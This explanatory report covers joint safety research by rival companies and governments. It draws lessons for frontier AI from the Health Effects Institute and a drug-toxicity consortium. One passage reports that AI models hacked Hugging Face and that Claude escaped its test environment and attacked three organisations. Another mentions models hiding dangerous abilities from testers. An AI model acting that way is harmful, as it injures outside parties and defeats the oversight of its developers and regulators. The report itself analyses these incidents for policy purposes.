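# Joint safety research by rival companies and government: precedents and prospects for frontier AI

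## What joint safety research is, and why rivals would join it

Joint safety research is work on the hazards of a product that competing firms carry out or pay for together. Carmakers have done it for exhaust emissions, drug companies for toxicity tests and airlines for flight data. It is a kind of pre-competitive research, meaning that all the rivals can use the results and do not compete for customers on them. The firms usually form a consortium, a group of organisations that carry out or fund a shared programme under a common agreement. Some members pay in cash, while others make in-kind contributions of staff time, data, computing power or access to their products.

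Governments sometimes join too. In its fullest form, the arrangement has four features: rival firms take part, public money pays for some of the work, a regulator takes part, and the members share the results. A regulator here is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules on the firms involved. It counts as taking part if it helps to pay for the programme, choose its questions or judge its methods, but not if its staff only read the published papers. Members can publish the results or share them only among themselves, and this choice affects who is willing to pay.

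In AI, the natural members are the frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As of December 2026, no AI programme clearly combines all four features, although some have two or three.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists what these companies could do together. They could attack one another's models to find dangerous behaviour, report accidents and near-misses to each other, share methods for keeping models to their intended aims, pool computing power, or build models only for testing. Much of this work consists of safety evaluations, which are tests of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves in harmful ways. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. A pause may be good policy, but it restricts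 what companies make, so it is not research in the sense meant here.

### Arrangements that look similar

The Frontier Model Forum is the best-known place where AI rivals meet about safety. It is an industry non-profit whose members, according to Felstead, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information through it voluntarily. The companies run the forum themselves, and no regulator is a member.

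The forum's AI Safety Fund, by contrast, pays independent researchers. Such grants can produce good work, but they don't require any company to open its data or models to a competitor, which is the hard part of joint research. The UK Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute put at £27 million in February 2026, also makes grants to researchers.

A standards body produces an agreed text. Its members may use research, but they can write a standard without discovering anything new, and a research programme can succeed even if nobody adopts its results as a standard.

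The United States provided a clear example of self-regulation on 29 September 2026, when six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) signed a one-page White House accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that they promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, and agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord governs how each company behaves but sets up no common research. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

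The same article describes the opposite extreme, in which the state does the testing itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. This works without cooperation between carmakers, but it requires a regulator with the means to test the product, and few governments have one for AI.

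### Regulators and government AI institutes

Most of the public bodies that test frontier models are government AI institutes, which test or study AI but have no power to enforce rules.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 and now part of the Cabinet Office, is the leading example. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee complains that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. That access had already proved fragile. In October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the AI minister announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked testing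 bodies outside the United States from such models.

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the regulator's proposed powers, which include pausing high-risk training and prohibiting deployment. Ministers have not adopted the proposal. In response to a different parliamentary committee, the government did not commit to an AI bill or to establishing AISI in statute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. At the start of December the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's evaluations.

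The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, appears in older writing as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 the president told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its legal powers remain modest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and evaluations of risks to national security. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release and other research.

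The centre also has modest resources. The Associated Press reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

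The European AI Office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, and order corrective measures. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The office first used its power to demand documents that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about the safety, security and outside evaluation of models, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

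The EU AI Office may lack the staff and budget to use its legal powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The distinction matters for a joint programme because a company that uses a test method accepted by a regulator has some assurance about its legal position, while an institute's approval carries scientific weight but binds nobody. A regulator can also press a reluctant company to hand over information. But a company may well speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine it. The four-feature arrangement gives up some of that openness in exchange for results with legal consequences, and it is an open question whether AI companies would accept this trade-off.

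### Why firms underfund shared safety work

Suppose a safety project costs 100, and its published result is worth 45 to each of three firms. The result is worth 135 to the three together, so the project ought to go ahead. But no firm would pay for it alone, because that would mean spending 100 to gain 45.

If all three firms split the cost, each pays about 33 and comes out about 12 ahead. If one firm left to wait for the published result, the other two would have to pay 50 each for something worth 45 to each of them, so they would stop. The firm that left would then lose its gain of 12, so no firm has a reason to leave. The project can still fail, because each firm has to believe that the other two will sign, and someone has to bring them together.

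Now suppose a government offers to pay half the cost, with no conditions, leaving the firms to cover the other 50. If all three join, each pays about 17 and gains about 28. If only two join, each pays 25 and still gains 20, so they can go ahead without the third. The third firm then gains the full 45 by free-riding, which means using shared results without paying for them. Each firm would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out. But if two stay out, the last would have to pay 50 for a result worth 45, so the project fails despite the grant.

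The government could instead pay the same grant only if all three firms join. If one firm then left, the grant would end, the other two would again lose 5 each by continuing, and the project would stop. The firm that left would lose 28 and gain nothing.

| Funding | Each firm's gain if all three join | If one firm stays out: the other two | If one firm stays out: the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | about 12 | would lose 5 each, so they stop | 0 |
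| Grant of 50, no conditions | about 28 | gain 20 each and go ahead | 45 |
| Grant of 50, only if all join | about 28 | would lose 5 each, so they stop | 0 |

The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold in real programmes. In this example, the firms value the research result equally, know each other's valuations, split the cost evenly and decide once, after seeing who else has joined. The project cannot shrink to fit a smaller budget. Once the result is published, no firm can keep another from using it, and a firm loses nothing when its rival uses it.

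The number of firms matters too. If a fourth firm also values the result at 45, three can pay 33 each and still come out ahead without a grant. The fourth then gains 45 by staying out but only 20 by joining. The first case, in which no firm wants to leave, depends on all three being needed. In a 2019 passage that Felstead quotes, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the harder situation, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in their own interest to defect. They were writing about competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but the same logic applies to paying for research once a project can go ahead without one of its funders.

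The conditional grant has a weakness that the arithmetic doesn't show. If one firm refuses to join, the government must abandon a useful safety project, and the public loses the benefit. A firm that doubts the government would do this may refuse anyway, or demand special terms for signing. Members could avoid this problem by letting only firms that pay use the results. That is reasonable for ordinary commercial research, but in safety research it would deny firms outside the project, perhaps the less careful ones, knowledge that would make their products safer.

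### Other reasons to join

Rivals may also join because an accident at one company can damage public trust in all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In November the Commons committee concluded that incidents of this kind had damaged trust in AI as a whole, though its summary included no measurement of the damage. A company can also gain customers from a rival's accident. The shared motive is probably strongest where buyers cannot tell which suppliers are safer, or where the political reaction affects the whole industry. The regulator the committee proposed, for example, would cover all developers, including those that had no incident.

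A firm benefits from a common method that regulators accept, because otherwise it must defend its own. Witnesses told the committee that developers now apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. In Europe, providers of the most advanced models have a legal duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so they have an interest in knowing which tests the AI Office will find adequate. A provider could ask on its own, but it would have better evidence if several rivals had tried the same method on their own models.

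Joint work can also be cheaper and better. Felstead notes that companies working separately duplicate effort, that some smaller developers lack the computing power for heavy testing, and that a competitor's testers may notice problems a company's own staff overlook.

### Reasons to stay out

A company's strongest objection is usually that joint research would reveal its secrets. Outsiders need to know things about how a model works to test it thoroughly. Methods that make a model more reliable also often make it more useful to customers, so a developer that shares one may give up a commercial lead. The example above left out this cost. If a rival's use of the result costs a firm 15 in lost business, the firm's gain of 12 becomes a loss of 3, and it will not join even when everyone else does.

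Firms may also worry about liability, because telling partners about a hazard creates a record that the firm knew of it, and courts and regulators may ask for that record. Disclosure can also lead to scrutiny. After the summer's incidents were publicly disclosed, the European Commission sent both OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, although a spokesperson would confirm only the requests. Although these were public disclosures, a company lawyer would still see a similar risk in reporting hazards inside a research programme.

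Antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, also deters companies from joint research. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a case can put them off, even when their fear is poorly founded.

### Governance, funding and verification

These motives conflict, and any programme has to solve three problems before rivals will join and contribute something of value.

Governance determines who chooses the research and who can block publication of a result. Firms may avoid questions that could embarrass them if they are in charge, and may contribute little if the government is. Including a regulator does not solve this, because a regulator that works with firms every week can more easily come to serve the firms it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Institutes face a related pressure. The Associated Press found critics worried that CAISSI, whose officials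 had recently begun to report informally to the White House, might have its findings altered or muted in deference to the technology industry.

When government and companies co-fund a programme, the conditions attached to the money can hold the members together or give one of them a reason to leave. Co-funding also affects whether outsiders trust the results, because a laboratory that depends on the companies it studies for next year's money has a reason to judge them leniently.

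Members also need a way to verify what the others contribute. Everyone can see whether a firm has paid its 33, but an in-kind contribution is harder to judge. A company can attend every meeting and still supply an old model, or a set of incident reports with the worst ones missing. One remedy is a trusted third party, an independent body that holds members' confidential data and releases only agreed results, but that body still has to know whether the data are complete. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, checking the final answer can miss a serious mistake and that testers need the entire set of steps the agent took. Such detailed records are also the ones a developer would be most reluctant to show a competitor.

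## The Health Effects Institute: emissions research paid for by carmakers and their regulator

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a non-profit organisation in Boston that pays scientists to study how air pollution, especially from vehicles, affects health. Competing carmakers fund it together with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates their vehicles' emissions, and anyone can read the results for free. It has therefore had all four features of the fullest form of joint safety research since 1980.

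### Why neither side trusted the other's research

During the 1970s, EPA was implementing the Clean Air Act's rules on air quality and vehicle emissions. In 2012, HEI's then president, Daniel Greenbaum, told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that manufacturers and the agency had disagreed substantially about the health science behind those rules. A carmaker saves money if its exhaust turns out to be harmless, and an agency that has proposed a limit needs evidence to defend it, so each could dismiss even a sound study by the other as self-interested.

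In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The research that followed did not settle much, and Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, called it "dueling, defensive science". According to an interview about the institute's founding in India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust* (2001), truck makers, who were facing regulation for the first time, were suspicious of the process, and both the industry and EPA were frustrated by the time they had spent arguing over health effects.

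In 1978 and 1979 the head of EPA and the carmakers' chief executives sought a way to produce research that both sides would accept, and they launched HEI in 1980. The companies probably had other reasons to agree. The law required health testing anyway, and a shared programme would cost each company less than running its own. They had also faced a federal antitrust case over an earlier agreement on smog controls, so joint research may have looked safer with the government as a partner.

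### Who pays

EPA and the vehicle industry are meant to pay equal shares of HEI's core budget. An older EPA description put the number of companies at 28, including engine makers and firms that only sell vehicles in the United States. Equal shares make it hard for either side to claim that the other bought a result. They also let public money fund more research. GAO, Congress's auditor, calculated in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) that EPA obtained $2 of research for each federal dollar.

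HEI's accounts give one total for all industry contributions, so they do not show how the companies divide their half. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* names 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors, among them Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. Industry gave about $5.25 million that year, so the average was at most about $280,000 per company, a very small sum for a large carmaker. The average was lower if oil companies supplied some of the total.

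The low fees may explain why HEI has survived free-riding, since the programme doesn't depend on any single company's contribution. Some firms seem to have left. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*, an undated and apparently older list, includes Caterpillar, John Deere, Mazda and PACCAR, none of which appears in the 2025 report. Tesla appears in neither. Unlike free-riders, sponsors get a say in HEI's priorities and in the choice of its board.

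### Who decides

The sponsors have most of their influence at the start. Every five years HEI writes a research plan after consulting EPA, the companies and other interested groups. The head of EPA and the industry must also agree on the members of HEI's board of directors, although no current employee of a sponsor may sit on it. After that the sponsors are supposed to stand back. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking for the sponsors' approval, and sponsors' employees cannot serve on those either.

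The Research Committee turns the plan into calls for proposals. According to the federal grant record republished by HigherGov, HEI expects to issue one call a year until 2030, each leading to four to eight studies. Outside experts score the applications, the committee reviews them again and picks the winners, and the board gives final approval after checking how the selection was made. The committee then oversees the work, which university scientists usually carry out.

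When a study ends, its authors must hand in a report of every analysis they performed, including those that found no effect. This matters because scientific journals prefer studies that find an effect. A Review Committee whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the study then meets in person to examine the report. At least two statisticians take part, and HEI's contracts entitle it to all the underlying data. The committee writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report.

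The separation addresses a conflict of interest that has little to do with carmakers. A committee that chose an expensive study and spent years supervising it has a reason to think well of the results, so HEI has someone else judge them.

Recent results suggest that HEI's findings do not always suit its sponsors. In studies HEI published in its latest reporting year, researchers led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped to reduce adverse birth outcomes. That supports regulating the companies that pay for the research. They also found that short-term local measures against traffic congestion had made little difference to birth outcomes, a result unwelcome to officials who favour those measures.

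HEI also declines to recommend policies. Its board worried that if the institute ever backed a rule, people would read its later findings as a defence of that position. But when EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in February 2024, HEI posted a notice that a reader could easily take for an endorsement. The notice, headed "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard", is still listed on the institute's *New SoGA 2025 Report* page.

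### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project began with research it had not funded. The Harvard Six Cities study followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for well over a decade and compared death rates with pollution levels. A second study used the records of hundreds of thousands of people enrolled by the American Cancer Society. Even after allowing for smoking and other differences, both studies found that people died at higher rates in places with more fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

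EPA relied on these studies when it set air pollution standards in 1997. Lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether the findings were reliable, and critics wanted the raw data. The researchers could not publish the data without breaking their promise of confidentiality to the people whose medical and personal histories it contained. But the critics had a fair complaint, because without the data nobody outside the original teams could check a result that would cost industry a great deal of money.

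EPA, industry and Congress all called for HEI to carry out a reanalysis. HEI's board appointed an expert panel to oversee the work, and an outside team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski received access to all the data without making the participants' records public. HEI was acting as a trusted third party, although it was protecting participants' confidential information rather than companies'. Experts who had taken no part then reviewed the team's work.

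Krewski and colleagues described their two-stage reanalysis in a special HEI report, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000). They first checked the data against original records and repeated the published calculations. They then tried different statistical models and added factors that the original authors had left out, to see whether the link between particles and deaths would disappear.

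The first stage barely changed the estimates. The Harvard team had estimated that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted of the six cities than in the least polluted, and the reanalysis put the difference at 28 per cent. For the Cancer Society study, the equivalent figure rose from 17 to 18 per cent.

In the second stage, the link between particles and death rates held in most of the alternative models, but it was stronger among people with less education. Sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal and oil, was also associated with higher death rates, and including it in the calculations weakened the association with particles. The original findings were sound, but it was less certain how much of the harm came from the particles and how much from other pollution that accompanied them.

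The reanalysis appeared three years after the standards it concerned, so it cannot have produced them, but it removed the argument that EPA had relied on figures nobody could check. EPA kept its annual limit of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air and later tightened it to 12 and then, in 2024, to 9. Many other studies had appeared by then, and nobody can say how much of the tightening was due to the reanalysis.

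The institute did not convince everyone. In July 2025, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* (Reilly, 2025) quoted Steve Milloy, a former coal lobbyist, who still dismissed EPA's claims about fine particles as "all lies". A shared referee can settle a dispute among people who have agreed to accept its findings, but Milloy had not agreed to that. In January 2026, EPA itself decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). Better estimates of the harm from pollution will have less influence on those limits if the agency no longer counts the value of preventing it.

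### Budgets and the cut in EPA's grant

HEI's accounts run to the end of June each year.

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for core research on air pollution | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Other | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
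| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

Total income rose slightly, but the core programme lost nearly half of its EPA money. If all the industry contributions went to core research, EPA's share of the combined EPA and industry funding for that research fell from 45 per cent to 30 per cent. The true split may be more even, because some industry money probably supports the energy programme. That programme studies people's exposure to pollution from oil and gas production, and HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and ExxonMobil among its funders. EPA funds the energy programme under a separate contract, so the extra $2.8 million it paid under that contract did not replace the missing grant for vehicle research.

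HEI has been spending its reserves. Its costs exceeded its income by $2.2 million in the first of these years and $2.5 million in the second, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million. Donors had restricted the use of most of what remained.

EPA's support had been steady in cash terms for more than a decade. In 2011 the agency awarded HEI $25 million over five years (EPOnline, *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality*, 2011). It gave the same amount for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019) and again for the five years to March 2025 (EPA, *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*). Inflation reduced what each grant could buy, but HEI could plan on about $5 million a year.

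The next grant, worth $15 million over five years, did not begin until September 2025, after a gap of five months. EPA's annual contribution has therefore dropped from $5 million to $3 million. The gap explains only part of the fall in income shown in the accounts for the year to June 2025. Three of the five months fell in that year, and if spending had otherwise been even, they would account for about half of the lost income.

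The cut came while EPA was dismantling its Office of Research and Development, which had employed more than 1,500 people in 2024. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, confirmed the plan in July 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee said it was "appalled" and demanded that the agency stop. EPA went ahead and replaced the office with one under the administrator's control, according to Environmental Health News' *Q&A*. HEI had listed both the research office and the Office of Air and Radiation among its sponsors. The new grant comes from the air office, which runs the programmes that HEI's findings are supposed to inform.

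The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) reports that Congress provided $8.82 billion for EPA as a whole in January 2026. That total does not guarantee HEI any funding. The grant record is more reassuring, because it lists the full $15 million as committed at the outset. But Reilly found that in spring 2025 EPA had cancelled many university grants midway because they no longer matched the administration's priorities. Notices on the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* page show that HEI was still operating in November 2026, when it invited early-career scientists to apply for three years of research funding.

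### Criticisms and replies

An obvious worry about HEI is that its sponsors choose the questions. The grant record describes HEI's main objective as funding research on needs identified by its public and private sponsors. Greenbaum replied that the sponsors advise on priorities but have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. This protects the results better than the agenda, because a carmaker cannot suppress an unwelcome finding but can argue for leaving a subject out of the plan. A topic that both the industry and EPA would prefer to avoid may have no powerful advocate.

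The current plan is somewhat reassuring. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Strategic Plan 2025-2030*, dated August 2025, includes research on how a changing climate will affect air quality, a subject the Trump administration does not favour. In September, EPA agreed to help pay for the plan's environment and health programme.

The rule that keeps sponsors out of reviewing also looks weaker in the energy programme. HEI Energy says it selects, oversees and reviews all research independently of its sponsors. Yet the 2025 annual report lists among the energy programme's peer reviewers one employee each from ExxonMobil's biomedical research company, the American Petroleum Institute and EPA. They may have commented only on literature reviews or planning documents. But HEI's claim to independence rests on a clear separation, and outsiders cannot tell from the list what these reviewers were asked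 to judge. The report names no reviewers from EPA or a carmaker for the core air pollution programme.

Speed is another weakness. HEI had completed only 4 of 49 projects when GAO examined it in 1986, six years after its launch. GAO expected 28 more reports by the end of that year and judged the research high quality, so much of the delay probably came from starting a new organisation. By 2012, HEI had funded more than 250 studies. Still, studies of long-term health effects take years, and careful review adds more time. HEI plans ahead for the questions regulators will face, which works best when the technology changes slowly. Carmakers redesign engines over several years, whereas a frontier AI developer may release several models before one such study is finished.

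GAO also found that EPA considered at least 44 per cent of the research highly relevant to current regulatory and policy issues. EPA may have found the rest less useful, and GAO suggested more open dialogue between the agency and the institute. Closer contact would make the research more useful to EPA, but it would also give the carmakers more reason to suspect that their regulator was steering the work.

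HEI's dependence on EPA is the hardest problem to solve. HEI has looked for other sponsors, and its global programme receives support from the Clean Air Fund, UNICEF and the World Bank, among others. But apart from industry contributions, non-federal grants and contracts brought in only $480,000 in the year to June 2025. Counting the energy contracts, EPA's share of all income rose from 52 to 56 per cent in the year its core grant shrank. The 19 vehicle and engine sponsors could replace the $2 million a year that EPA has withdrawn by paying roughly $105,000 more each. But they would then be paying for most of the core research, and HEI would lose the balance of funding that made both sides willing to trust it.

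### Research that needs no company secrets

HEI has avoided the most difficult part of cooperation between rivals, because its research doesn't require Ford to show Toyota an engine design, or either company to reveal its plans. Its scientists measure pollution in the air, test its effects in laboratories and compare health records across large populations. In one experiment, nearly 90 older adults breathed air containing different levels of ozone. In another project, three teams examined the effects of low pollution levels on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The sponsors contribute money, and those payments are easy to check. A finding that exhaust harms people applies to all the sponsors.

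The same arrangement limits what HEI can discover. It can estimate how much harm a pollutant does, but it does not check whether a company's cars are as clean as the company claims. Volkswagen, one of the current sponsors, admitted in 2015 that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. Outside researchers and regulators exposed the fraud by testing the cars.

AI companies could copy HEI most easily for research on harms that are visible from outside, such as the effects of chatbots on the people who use them. They could pay into a common fund and let an independent committee choose the studies, without revealing anything about their models. But to study whether an unreleased model can hide dangerous abilities from its testers, the scientists would need access to the model itself.

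## The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium: drug companies pooling toxicity tests

Since 2006, drug companies in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) have shared laboratory methods for detecting organ damage and the studies needed to check those methods, whereas carmakers could fund HEI's studies without sharing anything with competitors. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona, runs the consortium. Medicines regulators advise the companies and later decide whether to accept the tests. Public money helps fund C-Path, so the consortium has all four features of the fullest form of joint research.

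### Tests that only one company could vouch for

Before a new drug reaches people, its developer gives it to animals and looks for damage to their organs. The usual blood tests for kidney damage measure creatinine and urea nitrogen, waste products that build up when the kidneys stop removing them. But kidneys have a lot of spare capacity, so a drug can injure them badly before either level rises. A pathologist can often see the injury sooner under a microscope, but this requires a sample of kidney tissue, which researchers can rarely take in a human trial.

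Companies had developed newer tests in their own laboratories, but regulators could not rely on them. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, announced the consortium in March 2006, it said these tests were of limited value to it because no independent party had validated them, according to Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006). C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* adds that methods differed between companies, which left officials unsure which to prefer.

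### Members, money and patents

FDA and the University of Arizona created C-Path in 2005, according to *MOU 225-15-017*, an agreement between FDA and C-Path. The consortium started with eight drug companies, including Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. SRI International, a research organisation that had helped found C-Path, also took part. When the first results came out, C-Path counted more than 200 participating scientists from the sixteen largest drug companies, from research organisations, and from the American and European regulators.

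The FDA advised the consortium but did not join it. C-Path's president described the consortium's aim as agreement between the companies that would use the methods and the agency that would have to accept them (Woosley, 2010, *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*).

The companies also had to agree on who would own their discoveries. Members could patent safety tests developed through the consortium but had to give the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006). A company could therefore profit from an invention without shutting its partners out. Companies outside the consortium had no guarantee of access, which gave them a reason to join.

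When the consortium launched in 2006, it could draw on an institute, C-Path, that had already raised more than $11 million, much of it from the State of Arizona and local governments. The federal government later became a major funder. C-Path's *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025) puts the share of funding from FDA and its parent department at 43 per cent ($20.7 million) and the share from non-government sources at 57 per cent ($27.3 million). A day earlier, C-Path (2025) was still using figures that put the federal share at 56 per cent. These totals cover all of C-Path's programmes and do not list drug companies' fees separately, so they do not show what consortium membership costs.

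The companies' most valuable contribution is probably in kind. Members have shared more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten clinical studies to support the tests they submit to regulators.

### Seven urine tests for kidney damage

The consortium's kidney group considered 22 possible markers, substances whose level might reveal an injury, and had enough data to put forward seven. All seven are measurements of protein in urine: kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), albumin, total protein, β2-microglobulin, cystatin C, clusterin and trefoil factor-3.

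These proteins respond to kidney injury in different ways. A healthy kidney contains very little KIM-1, but injured cells make much more of it, and part of the molecule breaks off into the urine. Cystatin C constantly passes through the kidney's filters, and the small tubes behind them normally take it back, so more of it in the urine suggests that those tubes are failing. The level of trefoil factor-3 falls after an injury.

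The evidence came from 43 short studies in rats: Merck ran 20, Novartis 19 and FDA scientists 4, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009). Researchers gave the rats drugs and chemicals, some that damage kidneys and some that do not, for up to three weeks. They then compared the urine and blood tests with what pathologists saw in the kidney tissue.

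The regulators judged accuracy by a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. A score of 0.89 means that if someone picks one injured and one uninjured rat at random, the test will give the injured rat the higher reading 89 per cent of the time. These are the scores from the Novartis studies:

| Test | Damage to the tubes (135 injured rats, about 600 uninjured) | Damage to the filters (41 injured rats, 698 uninjured) |
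|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (older blood test) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Urea nitrogen (older blood test) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | |
| Total protein | | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | | 0.90 |

In Merck's studies, KIM-1 and albumin also beat both blood tests. Trefoil factor-3 did not, although it added information to them.

### How far the companies checked one another

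Under the founding plan, each company would share the details of its methods and then test another company's methods to see whether the results could be reproduced. The kidney group did much less of this than the plan suggests. KIM-1 was the only new marker that all three laboratories measured. For each of the other six, the submission relied on studies from only one company, either Merck or Novartis.

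The laboratories calculated closely matching levels above which a KIM-1 reading should count as a sign of injury: 1.87 times normal at Novartis, 1.88 at Merck and 1.77 at FDA, even though Novartis used a different strain of rat. But the FDA review team noted in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) that nobody had measured the same urine samples at both companies' sites. Both companies' KIM-1 measurements also depended on a method or materials from the same Harvard researchers, so the close match is weaker evidence that an unconnected laboratory would get the same result.

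The reviewers and the companies disagreed about which rats to count. The companies preferred to leave out rats that had received a toxic drug but whose kidneys looked normal. They argued that a high reading in such a rat might be an early warning, or that the pathologist, who examined a single thin slice of one kidney, might have missed the damage. Both explanations are plausible, but leaving those rats out also removes false alarms that would count against the test. The reviewers kept the rats in because the companies had not shown that a high reading predicted later damage. The scores in the table include these rats.

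The companies' pathologists also knew which rats had received which dose, which could have influenced what they saw. The FDA team proposed that Merck and Novartis read each other's slides. Instead, the consortium sent some of the slides to a pathologist at SRI International, which was not a complete outsider because it had been part of the consortium from the beginning. The FDA had asked for the slides to be relabelled and shuffled, but the Novartis slides kept their original labels and order.

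Even so, this second reading showed that, for 42 per cent of 141 rats, SRI and Novartis disagreed about whether the animal was injured. The SRI pathologist saw damage, nearly all of it slight, in 53 of the 57 rats that Novartis had graded as normal. The disagreement is a serious problem because the scores treat the pathologist's reading as the truth.

With SRI's readings in place of Novartis's, KIM-1's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and creatinine's from 0.66 to 0.62, so the new test still did better, but by a smaller margin. These scores come from the companies' preferred analysis and cover only two drugs. In the Merck studies, KIM-1 also kept its lead, but albumin no longer had a clear advantage over the blood tests.

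### What the regulators accepted

FDA accepted all seven markers on 14 April 2008. Its *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008) allowed companies to use them voluntarily in rat safety studies, in addition to the blood tests and microscopic examination. The companies had also asked to use five of the markers in early human trials when a drug had damaged animals' kidneys. FDA declined to approve the markers for routine use in people and said it would decide with each company, case by case, how to use them.

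The European agency reached much the same conclusions that month, and Japan's regulator has since accepted the markers too. The European agency was particularly concerned that the studies did not show whether a marker's level changed as an injury worsened or healed, which doctors would need to know before using the marker to monitor patients.

The decision was modest given the work behind it, but about right for the evidence, since only two toxic drugs, cisplatin and gentamicin, had been tested in all three laboratories. A company that used the new tests still had to do the old ones, so an error in the new tests was unlikely to let a dangerous drug through.

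### Qualification, and why it rewards sharing

Regulators call this kind of decision "qualification", meaning they accept a test for a stated use. Previously, a new test gained acceptance slowly, as papers accumulated and scientists came to agree on it. Under qualification, developers say exactly what the test is for, and regulators tell them what evidence is missing and can widen the permitted use as more data arrive.

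Qualification gives companies a practical reason to pool data. One company may have tried a test on only a few drugs, too few to convince a regulator. Several companies together can cover more drugs, and they may already have paid for much of the work. The kidney group, for example, relied heavily on studies that its members had designed for other purposes. Once a test qualifies, any developer can use it for the stated purpose without submitting the evidence again, as FDA confirmed for a later kidney test.

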